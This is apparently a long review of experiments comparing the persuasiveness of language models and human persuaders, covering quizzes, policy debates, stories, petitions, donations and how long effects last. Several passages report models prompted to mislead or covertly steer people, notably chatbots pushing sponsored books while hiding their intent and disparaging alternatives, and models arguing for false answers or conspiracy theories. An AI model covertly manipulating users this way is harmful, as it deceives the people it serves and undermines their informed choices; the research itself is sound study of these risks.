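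In the first two experiments, about 250 students talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On the first four questions, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model persuaded them 95% of the time if it had always been right before, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Students in the second experiment got no such feedback, and the rates were 90% and 89%.

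These rates are high partly because the fifth question was the one each student felt least sure about. In the first experiment, the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. A third experiment, with 420 students, instead used a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. The always-wrong advisor succeeded only 21% of the time with feedback, but still 48% of the time without it.

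The fourth experiment added human persuaders from Prolific and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. In 83% of all conversations with GPT-5, the participant ended up with the answer it argued for, compared with 65% for the human persuaders. Those figures include participants who agreed from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the figures were 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for humans.

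Knowledge seems to explain much of the difference between GPT-5 and the humans. GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of its conversations and the humans in 13%. Even when arguing for the right answer, the humans said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One person said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. On the fifth question, GPT-5 led by 13 percentage points when arguing for the truth (78% to 65%) and by 30 when arguing for a falsehood (63% to 33%), although the gap between these leads could be due to chance.

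The humans failed to argue for the assigned answer in about 9% of their conversations, and those conversations rarely succeeded when the participant disagreed. By a rough calculation, leaving those conversations out would raise the humans' success rate in disagreements by about 5 percentage points, far too little to close the gap.

GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the humans', with a median of 237 characters versus 56. The researchers delayed its replies in proportion to their length, so the typical wait was similar, at 30 seconds for GPT-5 and 32 for the humans. An AI can therefore keep a large lead over ordinary people without replying faster than they do. The researchers didn't test a version of GPT-5 that wrote short messages, so the experiment can't show how much of the lead came from length.

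Jones and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on firm opinions, because they asked how sure people were. They pooled the conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and the model's record couldn't affect the comparison between true and false advice. Among people who had the right answer, the predicted chance of giving it up fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among people who had the wrong answer, the predicted chance of changing it fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range. Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right, perhaps because they had actual reasons to set against the model's arguments.

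This may explain why people grew wary of Claude during the quiz but not of GPT-4.5 when they got no feedback. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right, so quiz takers could often tell when Claude said something false. Students got only about half of the reasoning questions right, so they had little basis for judging their advisor.

### Contested policy and the ceiling

The AI significantly outperformed the humans on all ten issues in the 2026 policy contests, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Part of that range is noise, because each issue had only about 420 conversations with humans and 650 with the normal AI. If the AI's true lead were the same on every issue, and single conversations varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, the ten measured leads would typically span about 3 points by chance. They spanned 6.6 points, so the AI's advantage probably depends on the issue, even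 within British policy. The debaters had picked the issues, so ones chosen at random might have suited the humans less.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the lead depended on any of 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that only two made a significant difference.

| Persuadee's starting point | AI's lead at the 25th percentile (pp) | AI's lead at the 75th percentile (pp) |
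|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the stance | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| Knowledge of the issue | 7.0 | 5.4 |

The first row could reflect a ceiling on the scale rather than a change in relative skill. Suppose a human persuader always closes 10% of the gap between someone's starting rating and the maximum of 100, and a model closes 20%. If the person starts at 20, the human moves them by 8 points and the model by 16. If they start at 80, the human moves them by 2 and the model by 4. The model's lead falls from 8 points to 2, although it is twice as persuasive in both cases. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of room on the scale may partly explain their result.

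People with firm opinions may be hard to persuade even when they are far from the scale's ceiling. A committed monarchist who rates abolishing the monarchy at 5 out of 100 could move up 95 points but may not move at all. The rating shows which side someone is on, but not how firmly they hold that view. The GPT-4 debates grouped topics by strength of opinion, but the groups matched the debaters' own feelings too poorly to show how strength of opinion affects persuasion. The 2026 results do show that the AI's lead persisted among people who disagreed with it.

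Among persuadees who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The AI's overall lead on this measure was 16.5 percentage points (interval 12.9 to 20.1). Some of these people would have crossed the midpoint without any persuasion, so the gap is more informative than the 48%. A conversion may also be a small change in opinion, because the measure counts a move from 45 to 55 but not one from 5 to 45.

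The AI's lead was smaller among well-informed people, who have less to learn about the issue, and this fits the idea that the AI persuades by supplying information. But the lead was only 1.6 points smaller, so knowing more did little to reduce the AI's advantage.

### Health stories

Stories are a harder test for a persuader whose strength is supplying facts. In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) ran three preregistered experiments comparing human-written stories from published research with versions GPT-4 wrote from the published descriptions and materials. More than 2,000 people read the stories, according to the two researchers' article in Stuff, *Your favorite story won't be written by AI* (2024).

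Chu and Liu measured transportation, meaning how absorbed readers became in a story, and counterarguing, meaning how much they mentally disputed it. Absorbed readers tend to argue less, which is one reason stories can persuade. They found that GPT-4's stories provoked less counterarguing than the human ones in two experiments and about as much in the third. In one experiment, readers were less absorbed in GPT-4's story than in the human one, and in the other two they were about equally absorbed.

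GPT-4's stories were often about as persuasive as the human ones, but the experiments were too small to establish equality. Hölbling and colleagues list two of the comparisons, which measured support for a health policy among 348 people and intentions to act among 386. If half of each group read GPT-4's version, the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is more than 7 points.

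Labels had a clearer effect. Readers who saw an AI label on a story were less absorbed, argued back more and held beliefs less in line with the story, whether a person or an AI had written it. In the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues, however, an AI label made little difference to how persuasive policy messages were. A story's power to persuade may depend more on readers' sense that someone lived through it, although the two sets of experiments differed in too many ways to confirm this.

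In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu thought AI was good at consistency and logic but still weaker than people at writing engaging stories. He was judging GPT-4, and current models may well write better ones.

### Which topics newer models have faced

The table shows the newest models that the studies described so far have compared with people on each kind of subject.

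| Subject | Newest models | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a right answer | GPT-5 | Prolific participants |
| Low-stakes opinions | Claude 3 Opus | Participants writing for a bonus |
| Contested policy | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 | Debaters and professional canvassers |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | Stories from published research |

Google DeepMind has tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, on health, but did not include human persuaders for comparison. Hölbling and colleagues found that subject area alone did not significantly explain differences between studies, but they had only seven studies, all with older models.

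Recent models have been tested against people with proven skill at persuasion only in the policy contests and the related test of charity appeals. On factual questions, GPT-5 has beaten ordinary participants by a wide margin, but a physics teacher would be a much tougher opponent on the reasoning questions than someone who lacks basic factual knowledge.

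## What counts as persuasion: ratings, attitudes, choices and donations

Campaigns want votes and charities want money, but most comparisons between models and people measure only survey answers. A model that beats people on one kind of measure may not beat them on another. Of the 12 comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, ten measured opinions of a policy, a claim or a message, and one measured intentions. The other measured behavior, using people's answers in the quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

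### Ratings of the message

Perceived message effectiveness is the measure furthest from behavior. Researchers ask readers whether a message is convincing, believable or thought-provoking. This is easy to measure because researchers don't need a control group or a question before people read the message. But readers may call a message convincing just because it repeats what they already believe.

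*Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used such ratings to compare messages from GPT-3 with messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Each of 852 online workers read one short message urging people to get a COVID-19 vaccine, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements such as "This message made me stop and think". GPT-3's messages scored significantly higher than the CDC's, although GPT-3's training data ended before the pandemic.

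Human editors helped GPT-3. Of the 92 messages it wrote, only 22 were usable without changes, and the researchers picked ten to represent its best work. One rejected message warned readers about rubella. The ten CDC messages came from the agency's website and social media, and the researchers didn't screen them in the same way.

The ratings also depended much more on whether the reader was vaccinated than on whether GPT-3 or the CDC wrote the message. Vaccinated people rated the CDC's messages 3.73 on average, and unvaccinated people rated them 2.73. GPT-3's messages scored higher than the CDC's by 0.04 points among vaccinated people and 0.25 points among unvaccinated people.

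In a second experiment, with 1,496 people, the researchers labeled messages as coming from the CDC, a doctor or an AI, or left them unlabeled. GPT-3's messages again scored higher than the CDC's when there was no label. But the unweighted average over the four labeling conditions was 3.47 for GPT-3's messages and 3.48 for the CDC's, so GPT-3's advantage seems to apply only to anonymous messages. When messages carried the CDC label, as they would in a real CDC campaign, the agency's own scored slightly higher.

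Karinshak and colleagues also asked people about their attitudes to vaccination after they read a message. In the first experiment, unvaccinated people who read a GPT-3 message were 0.9 points more positive on a nine-point scale than those who read a CDC message. That is better evidence of persuasion than the ratings. But averaged over the four labeling conditions in the second experiment, GPT-3's lead on attitudes was less than 0.1 points.

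### Whether ratings predict persuasion

Communication researchers have long disagreed about whether such ratings are a good guide to persuasion. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes. The paper concluded that ratings are useful for testing messages.

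Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, argues that this correlation doesn't tell someone choosing between two messages whether the one with the higher average rating changes more minds. It shows that people who rate a message highly tend to hold the view it promotes. In the invented example below, the readers of both messages started with the same views, and half of each group were supporters.

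| Readers | Rating of A (1–5) | Agreement after A (0–100) | Rating of B (1–5) | Agreement after B (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 4.2 | 90 | 4.0 | 92 |
| Skeptics | 2.2 | 30 | 2.0 | 34 |
| Average | 3.2 | 60 | 3.0 | 63 |

Supporters rate both messages higher than skeptics do and also agree more at the end, so ratings and agreement are strongly correlated. Yet message A has the higher average rating even though message B is more persuasive.

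In a 2018 review, O'Keefe examined 151 pairs of messages that had been both rated and tested for persuasion. The message with the better ratings was more persuasive in 58% of pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so ratings may be slightly useful for predicting persuasion. Noise in the measurements of persuasion would also make a good predictor look worse than it is. Even so, GPT-3's higher ratings are weak evidence that its messages would have persuaded more people than the CDC's. The grades that OpenAI collected for replies to Reddit posts are also weak evidence of persuasion.

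### Stated attitudes and intentions

Most of the larger trials measured stated attitudes instead, which relies on people reporting their views honestly. As in Anthropic's test of written arguments, people who guess what the researchers are studying may exaggerate how far they have moved. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) explains that a warning can shift stated attitudes before people hear any argument. People who expect a very persuasive appeal may agree in advance to avoid feeling that they gave in. Others resist because they feel their views are threatened.

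Participants may politely overstate how much a conversation changed their minds, and a control group that has a neutral chat doesn't correct for this. People who have just discussed recycling have no reason to think the researchers want them to change their minds about the monarchy, so subtracting the change in their attitudes leaves any exaggeration in the measured effect. Comparisons between AI and human persuaders are less vulnerable to this bias, though they could still be skewed if, for example, people feel more obliged to please a partner who seems human. Hackenburg and colleagues note that politeness is unlikely to explain effects that are still detectable months later, as the AI's were.

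Intentions are closer to action because they concern something specific, such as getting a vaccination. But they are easy to state, and people may forget their plans or find them inconvenient.

Some evidence supports using attitudes and intentions to compare messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) examined 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message and found that the messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. These measures can therefore help researchers choose the better of two messages, but they don't predict how many people will act, because a message could persuade 30 people to say they will donate and only three to do it.

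### Choosing a book

Choices avoid some of these problems because what people get depends on what they choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalog of 5,495, expecting to receive it. They used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

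| How participants shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books and hide its intent | 40.7% |

The experiment can't show whether a model sells better than a bookseller, because no human persuader took part. The share was 61.2% with the persuasive chatbot and 22.4% with a search page. The neutral chatbot is a more informative comparison because it used the same interface as the persuasive one. Telling the model to persuade raised the share by 34.4 percentage points. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot, without labels, reported noticing any bias.

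Measuring persuasion by people's choices can overstate it when the options are close substitutes. A reader looking for a thriller may be happy with any of five, so a slight nudge can decide which one they take. To find out how much people valued the book they chose, the researchers offered them $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups.

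Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of real conviction, because people didn't give up promoted books more readily. But it also means that the persuasive chatbot mostly changed which books people chose and did not clearly increase the number who preferred a book to a dollar. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point in the search group.

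The models often promoted sponsored books by making the others look worse. They attached caveats to the others or described them blandly in a sentence or two. Conversations where the models did this more were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. But the models chose their own tactics, so this correlation doesn't prove that making the other books look worse caused those choices.

### Signing a petition

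*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that argued for a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, while a control group chatted about a neutral topic. To count as having signed, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and submit the form.

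The conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations to its organizers by 4.9% of a bonus payment, or about 8 pence. These are sizable effects for a short chat, and giving a campaign group an email address is a small but real sacrifice.

The experiments had no human persuaders. The researchers compared their results with earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found their own effects similar or larger. But the earlier experiments involved different causes and people, so the comparison can't show whether a canvasser would have collected fewer signatures here.

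The researchers then checked whether the versions of AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt type in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes in the second experiment, but it raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. One likely reason is that attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Someone who already opposes facial recognition may need encouragement to sign today more than another fact about it.

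This is good evidence that the best strategy for changing minds isn't necessarily the best for prompting action, but much weaker evidence that the two effects are unrelated. The rough 95% interval is −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation, which has 15 data points, and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, which has eight. Noise in the measured effects would also pull both correlations toward zero. O'Keefe's much larger collection of studies suggests that the two effects are related, though it predates conversations with models like these.

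Even a true correlation of zero among versions of AI wouldn't show whether AI's advantage over people extends to getting people to act. Testing that requires comparing AI with human persuaders.

### Raising money for Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues provided that test in the last of their four 2026 studies of AI against human persuaders. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

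| Comparison | Difference in average donation (pence) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI over control | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers over control | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI over canvassers | 14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |

The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Among those who gave, the average donation was 12.9 pence higher.

This is the best evidence that AI's advantage over skilled people extends beyond survey answers. The canvassers were raising money for a cause they knew, and participants kept whatever they didn't donate. However, people may give away part of an unexpected £1 more easily than money they already have. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The study also didn't include an AI limited to human speed and message length, so it can't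 show whether speed and length matter as much for donations as they did for policy attitudes.

Participants also rated their partners on 14 statements about how the conversation had affected them, such as whether it had stirred their emotions or helped them form a plan to act. The AI scored higher on all 14, although its prompt asked for only one strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who felt convinced may have given higher ratings on every statement. If so, the ratings are a poor guide to how the AI persuaded them.

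### Why "three times as effective" is less certain than the lead

The paper's abstract describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, based on a ratio of 3.2 (21.3 ÷ 6.6). That ratio is much less certain than the AI's 14.7-pence lead.

The AI's lead over the canvassers compares 1,528 people who talked to the AI with 1,019 who talked to a canvasser, so the control group cancels out. The ratio of the two effects does depend on the control group, which had only 341 people. If they happened to give unusually large amounts, both effects would look too small by the same amount, or too large if they gave unusually little. The table therefore keeps the lead at 14.7 pence and varies the canvassers' effect across its interval.

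| True canvasser effect (pence) | True AI effect (pence) | AI's lead (pence) | AI's effect ÷ canvassers' effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16.2 | 14.7 | 10.8 |
| 6.6 | 21.3 | 14.7 | 3.2 |
| 11.6 | 26.3 | 14.7 | 2.3 |

A calculation that also allows for uncertainty in the lead gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.1 to 11.5 for the ratio, so the data support the claim that the AI was at least twice as effective. "More than three times" is close to the best estimate, but the true ratio could easily be lower, or much higher.

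### One result on several scales

The choice of scale can make the same result look trivial or dramatic. In a hypothetical experiment, people rate a policy from 0 to 100 after a conversation. The average rating is 46 in the control group, 50 in the group that talked to humans and 54 in the group that talked to a model. Ratings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter.

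| Scale | Humans | Model | How a headline might put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect over control, in points | 4 | 8 | Model leads by 4 points out of 100 |
| Effect over control, in standard deviations | 0.16 | 0.32 | Model leads by 0.16 standard deviations |
| Odds of supporting the policy | 1.00 | 1.29 | Model raises the odds by 29% |
| Minds changed: extra supporters per 100 people, compared with control | 6.4 | 12.7 | Model changes twice as many minds |

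Every row describes the same ratings. "Twice as many minds" sounds more impressive than "4 points out of 100", but both are accurate. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the model's group would have the higher rating 54.5% of the time. The 64.4% from the GPT-4 debates is the same kind of statistic.

An effect size in standard deviations depends on which standard deviation researchers choose to divide by. If adjusting for people's initial ratings cuts the standard deviation from 25 points to 10, a model's 4-point lead becomes 0.4 standard deviations instead of 0.16.

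Counting changed minds can also make a lead look larger. In the 2026 policy contests, the AI led the groups of humans by 4 to 8 points in attitude change, but by 16.5 percentage points in the share of opponents it converted.

Ratios can grow almost without limit when the smaller number is near zero. In the book experiment, people were 2.7 times as likely to choose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot as with the search page, and their odds of doing so were 5.5 times as high. Compared with the 20% expected by chance, the chatbot raised the rate by 41.2 percentage points and the search page by 2.4. The ratio of these two increases is 17, but it is unreliable because the search page's increase was not significantly different from zero.

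## How long the changes last

Nearly all the effects described above come from ratings or choices made minutes after the persuasion attempt. A campaign usually needs a change of mind to last for weeks or months. In the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far, most of the effect had disappeared after 5 to 10 months for both AI and human persuaders, though the AI's remaining effect was slightly larger.

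### Measuring a lasting effect

To find out whether a change has lasted, researchers contact the persuadees again and ask the same questions. They also need to contact the control group, because opinions change for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

Measuring how much of a persuasive effect lasts requires a control group, because later events can also change opinions. Suppose people rate their support for abolishing the monarchy at 40 out of 100 before a conversation, 52 straight after it and 46 ten months later. If the control group stayed at 40 on the first day but was at 44 ten months later, perhaps because of a royal scandal, the conversation accounts for only 2 of the remaining 6 points. So 2/12, or 17%, of its original effect remains. Comparing people only with their own first ratings would give 50%.

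Researchers also have to calculate retention from the same people at both times. If the people being persuaded initially moved by 10 points on average, but those who answered the second survey had initially moved by 14, a later effect of 5 points among those respondents is 36% of their original change, not 50%.

### When people don't come back

Dropout is a bigger problem in surveys taken months later than in those taken the same day. If people who disliked being lectured by an AI skip the later survey, the AI group is left with those who responded well to it, and the AI's effect looks more durable than it was.

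Lee bounds, the worst-case adjustment from the 2026 contests, can show how much unequal dropout could bias the comparison. Suppose 1,000 people talk to an AI and 1,000 to a human, and 700 of the AI group return but only 665 of the other group. The AI group then has 35 extra people, or 5% of its returners. Removing its 35 highest ratings gives the lowest plausible estimate of the AI's lead, and removing its 35 lowest ratings gives the highest.

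If ratings adjusted for people's first answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, removing the top 5% of a group lowers its average by 2.2 points. That is small compared with an immediate lead of 5 or 6 points, but it would eliminate a lead of 1.5, so long follow-ups need nearly equal return rates between groups.

The method assumes that the type of partner affected people's willingness to return in only one direction. If the AI put off skeptics and slow human typists put off impatient people, the two groups could return at equal rates and still contain different kinds of people. The bounds would then be narrow but misleading.

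Researchers can also fill in the missing answers. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked their immediate results by assuming that no one who dropped out before the second rating had changed their mind. This lowered GPT-4o's effect in the first experiment only from 8.4 to 8.2 percentage points, because few people had dropped out.

### AI and human persuaders after 5 to 10 months

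In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the persuadees from their contests to take a new survey. In the three studies of policy attitudes, 2,782 people (about 69% of the original participants) answered. They rated every issue they had discussed, a median of 10 months after the contests with laypeople and debaters and 5 months after the one with canvassers.

| Comparison | Straight after (pp) | 5–10 months later (pp) | 95% interval for the later effect | Retention |
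|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI over control | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans over control | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |
| AI over humans | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 | 27% |

The researchers reported the first two retention figures, and the third is 1.5 ÷ 5.6. The AI was still more persuasive than the humans, but its lead had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size. The return rates of the AI and human groups did not differ, and the lead remained when the researchers calculated bounds and when they reweighted the data to account for missing participants.

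The AI's lead over humans lasted better than either effect because the estimate for the humans fell almost to zero. If AI and humans had both kept 14% of their effects, the lead would also have shrunk to 14%, or 0.8 points. That figure is well within the interval for the lead, so the data are consistent with both effects having faded at the same rate. They are good evidence that the AI's lead outlasted the conversation, but weak evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion.

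The results also don't show that the human persuaders had no lasting effect. The interval reaches 1.9 points, about a quarter of the original 7.3, so it would be misleading to divide 1.9 by 0.4 and call the AI nearly five times as persuasive after several months.

Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, as it might have if the AI's long, fast replies had discouraged people from questioning them. Earlier research suggests that opinions formed with less scrutiny are less stable.

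The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, so they had not committed in advance to a date or a prediction. They did reuse the regressions they had planned for the immediate results, which left them little freedom to choose an analysis that gave favorable results. The pooled figures mix people surveyed after 5 months with others surveyed after 10, so they don't show how much of the loss happened between those points.

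In the donation study, participants received a new £1 about 4.5 months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (interval −2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7 pence more on the day of the conversation.

That result doesn't show that effects on donations fade faster than effects on attitudes. If the AI's lead in donations had lasted as well as its lead in attitudes, it would have been about 4 pence, which is inside the interval. But a charity could not count on one conversation to produce a second gift months later.

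### What remains after a month

The earlier follow-ups were shorter and had no human persuaders. One month after the first of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants who had talked to GPT-4o or read a message it had written. One set of conversations covered ten issues and the other covered a much wider range.

| What people received | Straight after (pp) | One month later (pp) | Retention |
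|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten issues | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Conversation, many issues | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| Static message, ten issues | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

The paper presents the first two rows as evidence of durable attitude change, and a shift of more than 3 points a month after a nine-minute chat is substantial. It gives less attention to the third row. Conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive than the static message on the day, but that advantage shrank by a statistically significant 2.84 points over the month (P = 0.019), leaving almost no difference between the two.

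The comparison after a month is imprecise, though. Conversation's remaining lead was 0.1 points, with an interval of very roughly −1.7 to 1.9 based on the published standard errors. The data therefore also fit a lead of 1.2 points, which conversation would have had if both formats had kept 40% of their effects. So static messages don't necessarily have longer-lasting effects than conversation. But a campaign that chose chatbots over written messages because of the immediate results might gain much less than it expected.

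The effects of chatbots that argued about presidential candidates faded at a similar pace. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, puts the immediate effect in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* at around 2 to 3 points out of 100 and reports that roughly a third of it remained a month later. That remainder is at most about 1 point, and the US conversations took place a few months before the vote. The result therefore only partly answers critics who thought the shifts were too volatile to matter, although the commentary treats it as an answer to them.

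These results also suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If an effect kept 39% of its size every month, less than 1% would remain after five months. In the 2026 contests, 14% of the AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues, but even the low end of the interval for the AI's later effect, 0.4 points, is 3% of the original effect. Perhaps most people return to their old opinion within weeks while a few change their minds permanently.

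Shorter follow-ups can make an effect look permanent. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which talking to an AI made them more willing to accept that they might be wrong. After 14 days, the measured effect was 102% of its original size. But the uncertainty interval for the change between the two surveys includes a loss of about half the effect, so the effect may have faded despite "no detectable decay". *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed only 47 people, for 14 to 16 days, and acknowledges that this can't show what happens over months.

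### Conspiracy beliefs and a flagged paper

The best-known evidence that AI persuasion lasts comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which believers discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued against it. Their belief in it fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Their belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell.

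*Science*, which published the paper, has since attached an expression of concern to it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults. The paper's rules for screening out participants differed from those in the code that produced the results, and the public dataset contained extra rows added by a code-merging error. The researchers reported the faults to *Science* themselves and supplied a corrected analysis. They say its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

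The journal was still evaluating that analysis when it issued the notice, and no formal correction appears to have followed. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the immediate effect. The exact figures are less certain until *Science* finishes its evaluation. These include the figures for the two-month follow-up, which depend on who was screened out and who came back.

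Another experiment tested durability by asking about a new event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, people with conspiratorial views about an assassination attempt on Donald Trump discussed them with a model, while a control group discussed something irrelevant or read a fact sheet. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, those who had discussed their beliefs were half as likely as the control group to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. They couldn't simply have been repeating an earlier answer, since nobody had asked them about that event before. However, "half as likely" could mean 20% rather than 40%, or 2% rather than 4%.

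Changes to conspiracy beliefs may last longer than changes to policy views. Someone who learns that the evidence for a conspiracy is false has a specific reason not to return to the old belief, whereas someone persuaded that the pension age should rise will keep hearing good arguments against it. That would explain why the policy effects faded so much, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of belief over the same period.

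Neither of these conspiracy experiments had a human persuader. They show that a model's effect can last two months, but not that a patient friend with the same evidence would have had a weaker or shorter effect.

### Canvassers at the door

Human persuaders can also change minds for months. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with canvassers partly because field experiments had found that canvassers durably shift political attitudes. The best known are by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, political scientists who reported in 2016 that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

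In later experiments, published in 2020, Kalla and Broockman compared two kinds of doorstep conversation about unauthorized immigrants. Arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, the conversations reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is 2 points, about as much as remained of the AI's effect in the 2026 follow-up.

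The similarity is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in country, subject and delay, but it gives some reason to doubt that human influence disappears while AI influence lasts. The 0.4 points remaining from the human persuaders in 2026 is an average over laypeople, debaters and canvassers, who all typed to strangers about issues such as the Parthenon Marbles. This average is weak evidence about the lasting effect of a trained canvasser on someone's doorstep.

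Personal stories mattered in the doorstep experiments, but in the 2025 British experiments a model that supplied facts had a larger immediate effect than one that used deep canvassing, a method based on such doorstep conversations. The strategy with the larger immediate effect may not have the larger lasting effect. For example, a strategy that moved people by 10 points and kept 15% of that change would leave 1.5 points, less than the 2.4 left by one that moved them by 6 points and kept 40%. To test this, researchers would need to run an AI and doorstep canvassers side by side and contact both groups again months later.

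### Whether repeated conversations add up

If one conversation fades, a persuader can hold another. How much this helps depends on what the second conversation does. Suppose each one moves people by 9 points and 40% of any effect remains a month later, which is close to the results for GPT-4o. If the effects simply add, the total just after the nth monthly conversation is:

total effect = 9 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.4)

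This gives an effect of 9 points after the first conversation, 12.6 after the second and 14.0 after the third, levelling off at 15. By then, the effect would fall to about 6 points before each new conversation. But if the later conversations repeat the same arguments, they might only restore the effect to 9 points, and it would fall to 3.6 between conversations.

No published experiment appears to have tested which of these is more accurate, or whether AI gains more from repetition than people do. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question to future research. Many of their persuadees had several conversations, but on different issues within each study. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset that could help, with more than 30,000 conversational turns and a measure of persuasion after every session. The paper notes that most earlier work looked only at the immediate effect of a single exposure.

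The quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one reason to doubt that the effects would keep adding up, because people grew warier of the model's false advice over ten questions. A model that told the truth might not have become less persuasive in the same way.

Hearing the opposing case later can also undo a change in belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. In an election, both parties can use the same models, so a voter may hear the opposing case long before the effect of the first conversation would have faded on its own.

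## What pooled analyses find

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average. The main one on language models, by Hölbling and colleagues, covered experiments available by May 2025 and found almost no difference in how persuasive models and people were. The average is fairly precise, but some individual comparisons favor models and others favor people. None of them includes the models that beat debaters and canvassers in 2026.

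### How a random-effects meta-analysis works

Researchers first convert every result to a common scale, usually Hedges' g, and then take a weighted average. If all the experiments measured the same true effect, the most precise ones should dominate. But there is no reason to expect GPT-3's lead over a health agency to equal GPT-4's lead over a debate opponent. A random-effects meta-analysis therefore lets the true effect vary between experiments and weights each result like this:

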